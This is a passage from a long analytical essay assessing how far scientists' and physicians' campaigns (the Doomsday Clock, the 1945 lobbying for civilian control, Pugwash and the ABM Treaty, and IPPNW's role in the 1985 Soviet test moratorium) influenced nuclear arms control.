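Other critics worry that the Clock alarms people less over time. Between 1953 and 1991 the hands ranged over 15 minutes, and since 2020 they have moved by 15 seconds. "What does it mean to go from 89 seconds to 75 seconds?" Cirincione asked 404 Media, though he thinks the danger is real and would keep the Clock. When the board moved the hands by one second in 2025, it explained that even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger. In *Doomsday Clock Needs Adjusting*, the peace campaigners Benjamin and Davies (2025) thought the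 small move had instead hidden a dire statement, and that hardly anyone had noticed.

*How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of*, an essay reprinted in Scientific American (2018), argues that a clock implies inevitable disaster and so encourages fatalism. It also argues that press coverage full of mushroom clouds and missiles may make pre-emptive attack seem more acceptable, but this claim is speculative and the essay offers no data for it. Bell replies to such complaints that the Bulletin's readership is growing and that a plain statement by scientists would not reach as many people. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2019*, Brown answered critics who call the Clock a gimmick by asking "how else can we communicate" the danger.

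### Attention without a traceable decision

Growing readership is evidence that the Clock reaches people, but it doesn't show what they do next. Cirincione claims that the Clock "works" and has "a proven track record", but gives no example of a decision it influenced. In 2022, Vaidyanathan urged the Bulletin to study systematically how the Clock affects public perceptions of nuclear risk. Such a study could show a change in attitudes, but not that the change influenced government decisions.

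The 1980s are the most promising period in which to look for an effect. The board set the Clock at three minutes to midnight in 1984, newspapers and cartoonists took it up, and the superpowers then signed major treaties in 1987 and 1991. Kelvey concludes that too many other factors were involved to say whether the Clock contributed. The Bulletin's own timeline credits Reagan and Gorbachev with the 1987 treaty and cites public opposition in Western Europe as its inspiration. The Clock may have fed that opposition, but millions of people living near the missiles had reason enough to object without it. Wellerstein considers press coverage a reasonable measure of the Clock's success, but when asked about public outcry and radical change, he said the Clock had never produced them.

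### The campaign for civilian control

The atomic scientists had more effect when they lobbied over a particular bill. The best comparison is between two of their efforts in 1945, one that failed and one that succeeded. The physicist von Hippel (2024) describes both in *Not just Oppenheimer*, an article for the Bulletin.

In the first, a group led by James Franck at the Chicago laboratory urged the government not to use the atomic bomb on Japanese cities without warning. The Franck Report, which Rabinowitch mainly wrote, predicted that a surprise attack would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union, and proposed a demonstration before representatives of the United Nations. The report went to a secret committee under Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. The committee asked Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton whether a demonstration could end the war. They replied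 that they could not propose one that was likely to end it, and the report had no effect.

The second effort concerned who would control nuclear research after the war. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored a bill drafted by the War Department, and younger scientists feared that it would place even university research under military secrecy. Prominent scientists again took the other side, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly. The younger scientists sent representatives to Washington from each of the wartime laboratories. Within a month they had a small office staffed by volunteers, and they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Politicians and journalists were eager to meet them. By the end of 1945 the May-Johnson bill had stalled, and a rival bill proposed a civilian-led Atomic Energy Commission. Congress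 passed a version of the rival bill in 1946.

Both times, the scientists had much the same knowledge and failed to persuade their senior colleagues. The main difference was that the second decision was public, so they could bypass their own leaders and offer a specific alternative to legislators who had a bill to vote on. The Franck group could not do this, because the only people who could act on its report had already chosen their advisers.

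This evidence is much better than any available for the Clock. The scientists opposed a named bill before it stalled, and the law that replaced it met their main demand. But von Hippel is a long-standing arms control campaigner writing in the magazine that the campaigners founded, and he does not examine how far Congress might have turned against military control without them. The Bulletin's part was also modest, since its first issue appeared in December 1945, when the lobbying was well under way, and the Federation did most of the work in Washington.

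The success did not last. Public interest faded, and most of the scientists went back to research and teaching. The United States developed the hydrogen bomb although many of them objected. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Scientists who favoured agreements with Moscow came under heavy surveillance, and the Federation declined until its new president revived it in 1970.

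The Bulletin kept publishing through those years and gave scientists a place to argue about arms control when few of them had access to officials. That may well have mattered more than the Clock, partly because the Bulletin's editor was also helping to run Pugwash. But it is hard to find a treaty or a weapons decision that began in the magazine. Von Hippel credits an article by the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe with making the technical objections to missile defence accessible to members of Congress, who debated it at the end of the 1960s. That article appeared in Scientific American, not the Bulletin.

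## Did the Pugwash conferences help to produce arms control treaties?

The Pugwash conferences probably helped to produce the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. But nobody has shown that the two governments would have failed to agree without them. The case that Pugwash helped to produce the 1963 treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test is weaker, although its members often cite that treaty.

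### How a Pugwash conference works

A committee of five ran the early conferences: Bertrand Russell as chairman, the physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat from Britain, Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States and Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. They invited people as individuals and held the discussions in private.

The time between sessions mattered too. *Dialogue Across Divides*, a sympathetic history by Christiansen and Simonen (2025), describes "walks in the woods" and plenty of free time as a hallmark of the conferences, because participants had few other chances to get to know people from the rival bloc. The scientists took much of this format from gatherings of intellectuals that Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the first conference, had held at his lodge in Pugwash since 1955.

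Pugwash's national groups raised money, paid for their own scientists' travel and ran their own activities at home. Many were based in their country's academy of sciences. By the late 1960s Pugwash held one large conference a year and several smaller workshops. Its twentieth-anniversary meeting drew 223 participants from 47 countries. Frank conversation is harder in a group that large, so the workshops probably mattered more for persuasion.

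Rotblat wrote that the meetings were "never intended to be a purely academic exercise", since most participants had some access to policymakers and many advised their governments. At a meeting in Paris in June 1967, for example, a handful of French, American and Soviet scientists devised a formula for stopping the escalation of the Vietnam War. Two of the French participants had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and with Henry Kissinger's help they passed messages between Washington and Hanoi. Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, later credited these contacts with laying the ground for the Paris peace talks. But McNamara was sympathetic to Pugwash and went on to attend many of its meetings. The war also continued for years.

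### Why scientists opposed missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile destroys an incoming nuclear missile before it reaches its target. In the early 1960s both superpowers were developing such weapons, and the Soviet Union had begun to build a system around Moscow. A group of American scientists argued that these weapons, though purely defensive, would make nuclear war more likely because they would weaken what specialists call arms-race stability and crisis stability.

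The arms-race argument is about cost. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a defence that can stop 300 of its rival's. The rival can restore the old threat by adding 300 warheads, which the scientists expected to be cheaper than building the defence. Both sides would then have spent a great deal of money and there would be more warheads in the world, but neither side would be safer.

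The crisis argument is that missile defences give each government a reason to strike first in a crisis, and to fear that the other will. Suppose both sides have 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 300. A country that attacks first and destroys 700 of its rival's warheads on the ground faces retaliation by only 300, all of which it can stop. Without the defence, those 300 would destroy its cities, so a first strike would be suicidal.

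Both arguments assume that a country is safest when its rival can also retaliate, but the Soviet armed forces did not think this way. Their plans still called for striking first if an American attack seemed imminent, which makes little sense if the aim is crisis stability. According to *H-Diplo Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), even the Soviet scientists at Pugwash did not accept the logic of mutual deterrence at first, and their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them.

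### From American scientists to Soviet leaders

The case for Pugwash's influence comes mainly from Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* and has four steps:

1. American scientists concluded that missile defence would be dangerous.
2. They persuaded influential Soviet scientists, at Pugwash and in smaller meetings that grew out of it.
3. Those scientists put the argument to Soviet leaders.
4. The argument led the leaders to accept limits.

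Few people dispute that the argument began in America, where the scientists worked it out before taking it abroad. Nothing suggests that a Pugwash meeting produced it. In this case the talks spread an existing policy, although people often recommend unofficial talks as a place to invent new ones.

The evidence that the Americans changed Soviet minds is also strong. The clearest example is the head of the Soviet delegation, apparently the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov. Accounts of his views vary, but they suggest that he was deeply sceptical of the case against missile defence in January 1964 and had become more sympathetic to it later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings. The Americans had been trying to persuade him, so they had some reason to overstate their success.

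But Soviet scientists later gave a similar account. After Ronald Reagan announced his plan for missile defence in 1983, a group of them wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today, their letter credited American physicists with helping to persuade leading Soviet colleagues, in the late 1960s, that missile defence would not work and would do harm. The group wanted American help against Reagan's plan, so they may have been flattering their readers. But they were describing senior colleagues in their own academy, and they had less reason than the Americans to invent the story. They dated the change of mind later than 1964, which suggests that the persuasion took years.

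Much of the work happened outside the main conferences. The chemist Paul Doty led the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, a group that held its first US-Soviet meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, a guide to the group's archive, describes two weeks of informal, off-the-record talks. The Ford Foundation provided the funding, and Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured his academy's cooperation.

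Evangelista's evidence suggests that these extra meetings were crucial, because the conferences alone gave the Americans too little time with their Soviet colleagues. Pugwash still deserves some credit, since the two groups had almost no contact on nuclear questions before 1957 and would hardly have known whom to invite.

A few Soviet citizens reached the same view as the Soviet scientists without meeting Americans, by reading American articles and thinking for themselves, though Evangelista considers them unusually independent. Most American writing also argued from American interests, so a Soviet physicist had more reason to listen to a colleague he had known for years, who explained why limits would be good for the Soviet Union.

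These scientists' influence on the leadership is harder to trace, though they certainly had access. Some had personal or institutional ties to members of the small group that decided arms control policy, which included the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister. Soviet officials attended when Doty's group met in Moscow in December 1967. Minutes published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that Millionshchikov and Doty shared the chair and that a lunch was planned with Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy. Historians know of one occasion when Keldysh argued for a strategy based on deterrence at an important meeting about the country's offensive missiles.

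The Americans were well connected too. The National Security Archive's list of participants includes Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and several past or present members of the President's Science Advisory Committee. Richard Garwin, another American participant, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the group would meet at the headquarters of the Soviet Academy.

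Soviet leaders also seem to have paid attention. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and the leaders learned of the disagreement. Evangelista argues that a KGB agent among the Soviet participants may have reported directly to the leadership.

However, there is very little evidence that scientists put the argument to the leaders in person. They may have done so and nobody has found the record, since Soviet policymaking was secret and much of the evidence is still missing. Von Hippel's 1989 article *Arms Control Physics* names Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, as the two who helped to persuade their government, but it does not describe how they did it.

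Millionshchikov made larger claims in an internal report in September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed. He listed six agreements that in his view had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including that treaty and the 1963 test ban. Slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quote the report. Evangelista, who found the report valuable, points out that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued state support. But he was writing for the leaders of the Soviet Academy, who were better able than most to notice an outright invention.

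### Did the argument change the leaders' minds?

The last step is the weakest, because Soviet leaders could have accepted limits for other reasons. They certainly wanted some kind of agreement with Washington. Evangelista accepts that this was an important motive for Brezhnev and the prime minister but denies that it was enough. A government that still hoped to defend itself against missiles would hardly have given that up merely to improve relations.

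The Soviet Union might have agreed to limit missile defence if it had already lost hope of building a system that worked. By the early 1970s, earlier Soviet projects had failed and, according to some internal assessments, the technology was unworkable. If the leaders agreed with those assessments, they could get a treaty by giving up almost nothing. In that case, they would have signed whether or not anyone had explained crisis stability to them.

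One piece of evidence suggests that some optimism about missile defence survived in Moscow. The two sides added a proviso to the treaty that they would have to discuss future systems based on "other physical principles" before limiting them. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* explains that Soviet engineers were testing a powerful laser in Kazakhstan, in the hope that it could replace interceptor missiles. But this does not show that the leaders still believed in interceptors, which the treaty mainly limited. The head of the laser project also had powerful relatives who may have protected it.

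Soviet leaders also heard the idea through official channels. PIR Center (2024), a Russian think tank, quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told him over lunch that both countries could renounce major missile defences, which would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. That month, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was still sceptical. Soviet leaders did not need Pugwash to learn what the Americans wanted, but they may have needed their own scientists to convince them that the proposal was not a trick.

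In the years before the treaty, Soviet officials explained their position in terms of strategic stability, both in public and in private talks with the Americans. Evangelista takes this as a sign that the scientists' argument had reached the Soviet leadership. But the officials could equally have been repeating the Americans' reasons to show that they were ready to negotiate.

Two accounts look about equally likely on present evidence. Either the Soviet leaders were already pessimistic about missile defence and wanted a treaty regardless of the scientists' warnings, or they were still optimistic enough for those warnings to be decisive. Pugwash may have mattered even if the first account is right, because the Americans had told their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would fail against cheap countermeasures, as well as that they were dangerous. Some of the leaders' pessimism could have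 come from advisers who heard this at Pugwash, but I would not put much weight on that possibility without a document that shows it.

The treaty had a modest effect on the danger. It allowed each country two defended sites, later cut to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Neither government had firm plans for a nationwide defence against an all-out attack, so the treaty mostly banned something neither was about to build. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. The treaty's larger benefit was probably diplomatic, because it was part of the superpowers' first agreements to limit their strategic weapons, and later negotiators built on it.

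### A case chosen because it succeeded

The usual objection to studying only successes applies here, since people study Pugwash and missile defence because the treaty happened.

Defenders can reply that the case is meant to show how much such talks can achieve at their best, and how, not how often they succeed. If most of the benefit comes from a few large wins, the best case matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to pay for more talks. The reply is fair, but a funder still wouldn't know how rare the wins are. The Soviet participants were also unusually close to power, and talks whose members lack that access could do much worse.

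In 1983 Soviet scientists tried the same approach in reverse. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee to convince Washington, through their American colleagues, that Reagan's missile defence plan was a mistake. Von Hippel, who took part in many of these exchanges, judges that the committee's direct effect on the American debate was negligible, but he thinks it helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev not to build a rival system in space. The same kind of argument from the same kind of people seems to have worked in Moscow and failed in Washington, where the president had publicly committed himself to the opposite policy.

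Von Hippel also credits a series of Pugwash workshops on "non-offensive defence", the idea that armies should give up tanks and other weapons suited to attack. He and three West European participants were invited to write to Gorbachev explaining the idea. In late 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 10,000 tanks from service, half of them in Eastern Europe. Von Hippel says only that these contributions "probably" helped, and his caution seems right given that he co-wrote the letter.

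### The 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Governments had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how to verify an underground ban. American weapons laboratories claimed that seismic sensors outside the Soviet Union could not distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted monitoring stations and inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet government considered too intrusive.

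At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed a compromise for monitoring underground nuclear tests. Sealed "black boxes" of instruments would record seismic activity without foreign staff. Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, writes that this meeting and the discussions after it influenced the signing of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The influence cannot have been very direct, because the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

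The case for Pugwash's influence is stronger on radioactive fallout. The early conferences discussed its effects on health, and the US State Department's short history of the treaty links the treaty's origins to growing public attention to fallout. In the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, the historian John Krige suggests fallout as a place to start looking for Pugwash's influence. But the public had other reasons to worry. In March 1954, three years before the first conference, an American hydrogen bomb test dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat. Everyone aboard fell ill, one man died, and a public outcry followed.

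Historians nevertheless tend to associate Pugwash with both treaties. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, finds that a survey of their work by the historian Paul Rubinson makes a fairly strong case for influence. He notes that for each treaty Rubinson cites people closely involved in the negotiations who credited Pugwash directly. Karnofsky, who was writing for a philanthropic funder, adds that he had not examined a detailed case and wanted to learn more. The survey itself, *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson 2019), shows that Pugwash is hard to study because the conferences were private, the organisation is complicated, and it has no institutional archive.

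Members of Pugwash credit the network with much more. Street's list includes the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons. He reports that a working group at the 1967 conference reviewed the American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suggested changes to make them more acceptable, and that Pugwash ran workshops on chemical and biological weapons from 1959. This is good evidence that experts discussed the drafts, but Street does not identify a clause that changed as a result. Christiansen and Simonen also give a long list of treaties, yet on their first page they call the organisation's impact on world politics "modest".

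### Money, governments and critics

Pugwash's own donor was the first to test its independence. Eaton, a steel and railway magnate, saw the 1957 conference as one of several that he hosted, and he wanted to add philosophers, business leaders and journalists. He also had strong political views, and in a television interview in May 1958 he likened the FBI to the Gestapo. In September 1959 he urged the committee to immediately endorse a disarmament proposal by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He received the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960.

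Rabinowitch refused. He told Eaton that the conferences needed "self-restraint in public statements", because scientists from both blocs would come only if Pugwash took neither side. The committee also had a financial reason to distance itself from Eaton, since the Ford Foundation had turned down a request for money partly because it found Pugwash too political. In June 1960 the committee decided to weaken its ties with Eaton and to write what it called a true history of Pugwash. That autumn its American members announced in leading newspapers that Eaton would from then on attend only as a guest. The Soviet members thought their colleagues were exaggerating the problem, and resisted a proposal to drop the name "Pugwash".

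The official history should also be read with some care, because it traces the conferences entirely to scientists and gives Eaton little credit beyond his money and hospitality. The usual figure of twenty-two participants at the first conference leaves out Eric Burhop, the left-wing physicist who had stepped back from the project for fear of harming it. He attended, but the organisers agreed not to count him.

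The scientists broke with Eaton partly to please American opinion and another donor, but the break also showed that they would not let a donor set their political line. It left the American group short of money. The group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, about $500,000 in 2019 money, and it usually had to manage on roughly half. In 1964 it took in $21,000 and spent all but $500. Its finances improved in 1965 and 1966, when the Ford Foundation began to give substantial support, at one point about $20,000 a year.

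Pugwash found it harder to free itself from the influence of governments than from Eaton's. The Soviet state chose its delegates, hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, and tried to monitor and direct its scientists there, though its control had weakened by the time the conferences discussed missile defence. China picked delegates for political reliability, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards, and left in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test. The committee sometimes resisted political pressure. In 1969 the Czechoslovak group begged it not to discuss the Soviet invasion of their country, and the committee refused, which ended the group's participation.

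Western scientists had more freedom, but Krige argues that they were not independent either. He writes that Wiesner could be relied on to present official Washington's views without being told to. The US government also interfered at times. In the early 1960s, the State Department forbade members of an official arms control advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

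These ties to governments compromised the ideal of scientists speaking only for themselves, but they also made Pugwash useful. A Soviet physicist whom the state distrusted could not have taken an argument about missile defence to the leadership, and the officials who watched the delegation may have helped to spread what it heard.

Hardliners on each side saw Pugwash as a tool of the other. In May 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a study claiming that communists had exploited the conferences. The staff devoted twelve pages to Eaton and also attacked Russell, but said much less about the scientists. Soviet hawks accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism. By 1961 senior advisers to the new Kennedy administration were taking part in Pugwash, which weakened the Senate staff's criticism.

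Some of the most principled criticism of Pugwash came from its own members. By the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates treated nuclear deterrence as the starting point for discussion, and some Japanese members saw this as a betrayal of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which had called for an end to war. They had a point about the manifesto, but the argument against missile defence depends on deterrence, so Pugwash could not have made it if it had rejected deterrence.

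### What Pugwash does now

After 2002 a new secretary general, the Italian physicist Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, turned Pugwash towards regional conflicts in which nuclear weapons might play a part. He organised unofficial talks on Iran, Israel and Palestine, Syria, Afghanistan, and Kashmir. According to Christiansen and Simonen, many of the older members disliked the change and felt that East-West arms control had become a lower priority. Pugwash now runs four programmes, on nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, regional security, and science and security.

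Pugwash held its latest conference, the 63rd, in Hiroshima from 1 to 5 November 2025, eighty years after the atomic bombing. The Japan Times (2025) reported about 190 participants from around 40 countries and regions, while Hiroshima Prefecture counted roughly 150 invited participants from 38 countries. In a statement from its Council, Pugwash (2025) called the abolition of nuclear weapons necessary "now more than ever". The Council also adopted Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025), in which it appealed for dialogue and disarmament and praised the clause of Japan's constitution that renounces war. Rabinowitch preferred narrow statements to sweeping ones and would probably have wanted something more specific.

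Pugwash also continues to do more technical work alongside the appeals. In June 2026 Pugwash, its Finnish group and a disarmament project at SOAS University of London held a workshop in Stockholm on the consequences of nuclear war, and the papers appeared in November as Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

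## What did the physicians' campaign against nuclear war achieve?

IPPNW's clearest achievement is launching a campaign in 2007 that led to a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty now has 75 member states, none of which has nuclear weapons. The federation's best-known claim, made by its American and Soviet presidents, is that they helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to stop testing nuclear weapons in 1985 and to extend the halt through 1986. They may well have, but other people were urging the same thing, and the evidence isn't enough to separate one group's influence from another's.

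### Doctors speaking as doctors

Bernard Lown first tried a purely American campaign, founding Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1961, but by the late 1970s he thought it had failed to slow the arms race. In Spencer's *Lown, Bernard*, a 1994 interview, he recalled hearing the same answer a thousand times: "You can't trust the Russians." So he decided to show Americans and Soviets working together. He approached Evgueni Chazov, a friend of some twenty years and personal physician to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Chazov liked the idea but expected politics to overwhelm the movement and ruin both their careers. He agreed in March 1980, after hours of argument.

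The doctors based their case on medical knowledge. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist and co-president of IPPNW, was still making much the same case at a UN conference on 3 December 2026. According to the text published by IPPNW (2026), she told delegates that the bomb destroyed 42 of Hiroshima's 45 hospitals, and that the Nagasaki bomb killed some 900 staff, students and patients at the university hospital. She concluded, as the founders had, that doctors who have no cure must turn to prevention.

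National affiliates carried this message to local audiences. In the early 1980s American doctors toured the country describing what a bomb would do to the city they were speaking in, and IPPNW later published a similar study of Bombay. The federation now has affiliates in 56 countries and gets nearly 75 per cent of its money from individuals, according to IPPNW's *Vital Signs* (2026). Relying on individual donations protects it from pressure by any single funder, although its donors presumably want it to keep campaigning for abolition.

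The most striking use of the method came in June 1982, when three American and three Soviet doctors discussed nuclear war for an hour on Soviet television. Lown put the audience at 100 to 150 million. The doctors said that shelters would not save people and talked about the cost of the armed forces, a subject that Soviet broadcasters avoided. Jim Muller, one of the American doctors, flew the tape to New York before the Moscow broadcast, but the three big American networks declined to look at it.

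The medical argument does not by itself justify the campaign's policy positions. It shows that nuclear war would be a disaster beyond treatment, but a supporter of deterrence can agree and reply that fear of this disaster prevents it. Doctors have no special knowledge of which policy makes war least likely. IPPNW has nevertheless taken positions on test bans, the abolition of nuclear weapons and, since 2025, the use of AI in nuclear command and control.

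### The moratorium of 1985

In 1983 Lown began to argue that one superpower should take a step on its own and challenge the other to match it, starting with a halt to nuclear tests. Alexander Bessmertnykh, a senior Soviet diplomat, predicted that a Soviet halt would make headlines once, the Americans would ignore it, and the world would call the Soviet Union a liar when it resumed testing. Chazov also objected, because foreigners and Soviet officials would assume that the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, had approved anything he said.

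Chazov gave way in Los Angeles in January 1985, minutes before a press conference in the mayor's office. Lown's deputy had prepared three versions of a joint statement calling for a halt to nuclear tests. Chazov rejected two and signed the third, to the dismay of the Communist Party official travelling with him.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1985 | Lown and Chazov jointly call for a halt to tests |
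| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| May 1985 | Officials in Moscow tell Lown that he has succeeded, by his account |
| Summer 1985 | IPPNW formally calls for a moratorium in its "medical prescription" |
| 6 August 1985 | The Soviet moratorium begins, to last until the end of the year |
| October 1985 | The Norwegian Nobel Committee awards IPPNW the Peace Prize |
| December 1985 | Lown and Chazov accept the prize in Oslo, then meet Gorbachev in Moscow |
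| January 1986 | Gorbachev extends the moratorium by three months, and later to 6 August |
| 18 August 1986 | Gorbachev extends it to 1 January 1987 |
| February 1987 | The Soviet Union resumes testing |

IPPNW notes in its list of milestones that the Soviet announcement came weeks after its medical prescription, but Lown's account suggests that the Soviets had already made the decision. He recalled that at a Moscow banquet in early May 1985, several guests took him aside, congratulated him and told him when the announcement would come. If he was right, the prescription came too late to influence the decision, and only his earlier lobbying could have done so.

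There is stronger evidence that the earlier lobbying had an effect. Lown had the proposal before Gorbachev took power, put it to officials in Moscow in person, and apparently got credit for it from some of them. Vladimir Petrovsky, a Soviet diplomat, also confirmed to Spencer that Soviet officials had specifically discussed unilateral initiatives. However, Lown was recalling the banquet nine years later, and compliments made over vodka are weak evidence. He also admitted that he couldn't know how the party leadership received the Los Angeles statement. Soviet officials could have got the idea elsewhere, since Nikita Khrushchev had announced a unilateral test moratorium in 1958.

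Lown also cited a 1993 message in which Gorbachev wrote that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles would probably not have happened without Lown's help. Gorbachev wrote it as a tribute when Lown was retiring as president. Lown's memory of who said what first is also not always reliable. He credited IPPNW with prompting Ronald Reagan to say in 1983 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but Reagan had already said so in a radio address in April 1982.

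IPPNW's claim about the extension is more specific. In 1985 the Soviet government said any extension of its test moratorium depended entirely on the United States, which refused to join. Reagan said the United States needed to carry out tests that the Soviets had already done, according to The Press' *Moscow calls again for test pause* (1985). Lown and Chazov then met Gorbachev, probably just before a Moscow news conference that JPRS (1986), a US government translation service, dates to 19 December. A few weeks later Gorbachev dropped the condition and extended the moratorium.

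The timing fits another explanation equally well. In the same month, Gorbachev published a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, which would have lost credibility if he had resumed testing. Many people in Washington saw the moratorium as propaganda, and Reagan's officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and didn't need more for a while. *Kremlin sponsors peace rallies*, a newspaper report from August 1986, describes how the party's ideology chief organised rallies across the country after that month's extension. Propaganda was surely part of the motive. But a country that has just finished a test series loses little by pausing for five months and much more by pausing for eighteen, so the length of the moratorium suggests that Gorbachev also wanted a test ban.

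### Another set of advisers

The physicist Frank von Hippel gives the leading role to Evgeny Velikhov, who had organised the Soviet scientists' committee against Reagan's missile defence plan. Velikhov travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became one of his close advisers in 1985. *Citizen Scientist*, a long interview (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), traces the moratorium partly to Khrushchev's example, which the Eisenhower administration had followed within five months. Von Hippel also believes that the American nuclear freeze movement, which drew about a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982, convinced Gorbachev that some Americans were worth addressing.

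His account conflicts with Lown's less than it may seem to. Von Hippel does not claim that he or Velikhov thought of the moratorium. Lown counted Velikhov among the Soviet scientists who supported his proposal, and said he had introduced Velikhov to von Hippel at IPPNW's 1983 congress. American doctors had also helped build public support for the freeze. Gorbachev could have heard the same advice from Velikhov and from the doctor who had treated his predecessors, and each could honestly remember having persuaded him.

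The physicists added a way to prove that the Soviet Union had stopped testing. The Reagan administration was hinting that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a credible outside group could come and check. This was a remarkable offer from a government that had argued for decades over how many foreign inspectors to admit. In 1962 President Kennedy had insisted on at least five or six inspections a year, and Khrushchev had refused more than two or three.

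### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Von Hippel brought three candidates to Moscow in May 1986. An international group of parliamentarians could not monitor a moratorium that the United States had not joined, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with no official standing. Thomas Cochran, an NRDC physicist, proposed joint monitoring stations around the test sites in both countries. Velikhov obtained government approval over a weekend and signed the agreement, and the NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations.

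Seismologists from the University of California reached Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July 1986 and set up within 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that the seismologists chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used. This choice answered one of the main objections to a test ban, that a country could cheat by waiting for an earthquake and setting off a bomb during it.

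A Norwegian recording from 14 September 1979 shows why higher frequencies help detect small nuclear tests. A distant earthquake happened at nearly the same time as a test in Kazakhstan of about half a kiloton, a few per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's power. Between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations per second, the earthquake hides the explosion. Between 3.2 and 5.2, the earthquake has largely faded and the explosion appears as a tall, narrow spike. Von Hippel explained this to Gorbachev with an overhead projector in July 1986, after a meeting in Moscow of about 120 scientists who wanted a test ban.

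Gorbachev nearly stopped the project. When he took it to the Politburo, hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear sites without any concession in return. Afterwards he suggested to Velikhov that they should not go ahead. Velikhov says he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story comes only from Velikhov and his friends, but it is unusually good evidence of influence. The monitoring went ahead despite opposition in the Politburo and Gorbachev's own doubts because a few scientists had acted before the government decided.

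On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey held up one of the first recordings in the House of Representatives, which voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025, *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*). The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, removing much of the reason for testing new weapons, so the seismologists can claim only part of the credit for the resulting law. The law also required the president to negotiate a full test ban, which opened for signature in 1996. That treaty is still not in force, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since.

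The project showed that a secretive state might accept foreign instruments beside its most sensitive sites, and that a private group could run them when governments would not. It left open whether outsiders could catch a government determined to cheat, since the Soviet Union had invited the group and was not testing nuclear weapons when it arrived, and the group calibrated its instruments with chemical explosions. The arrangement was also one-sided at first, because Soviet seismologists did not get to Nevada until 1988.

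### Chazov and the Kremlin

IPPNW's critics had evidence of its ties to the Soviet state. Chazov treated Brezhnev and a later Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, and by Lown's own account "any statement he made had been approved by the Politburo". A party official travelled with Chazov to make sure he followed the party line.

The dispute broke out in October 1985, when IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize. Journalists and Western intelligence agencies publicised a 1973 letter in which Chazov and other Soviet doctors and scientists attacked Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident who won the 1975 prize. Reporters were haranguing Chazov about the letter at a press conference in Oslo when a Soviet television journalist collapsed, and Lown and Chazov resuscitated him. The American magazine Chronicles still called Chazov a "great Soviet court physician" and said his masters had authorised the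 attack on Sakharov.

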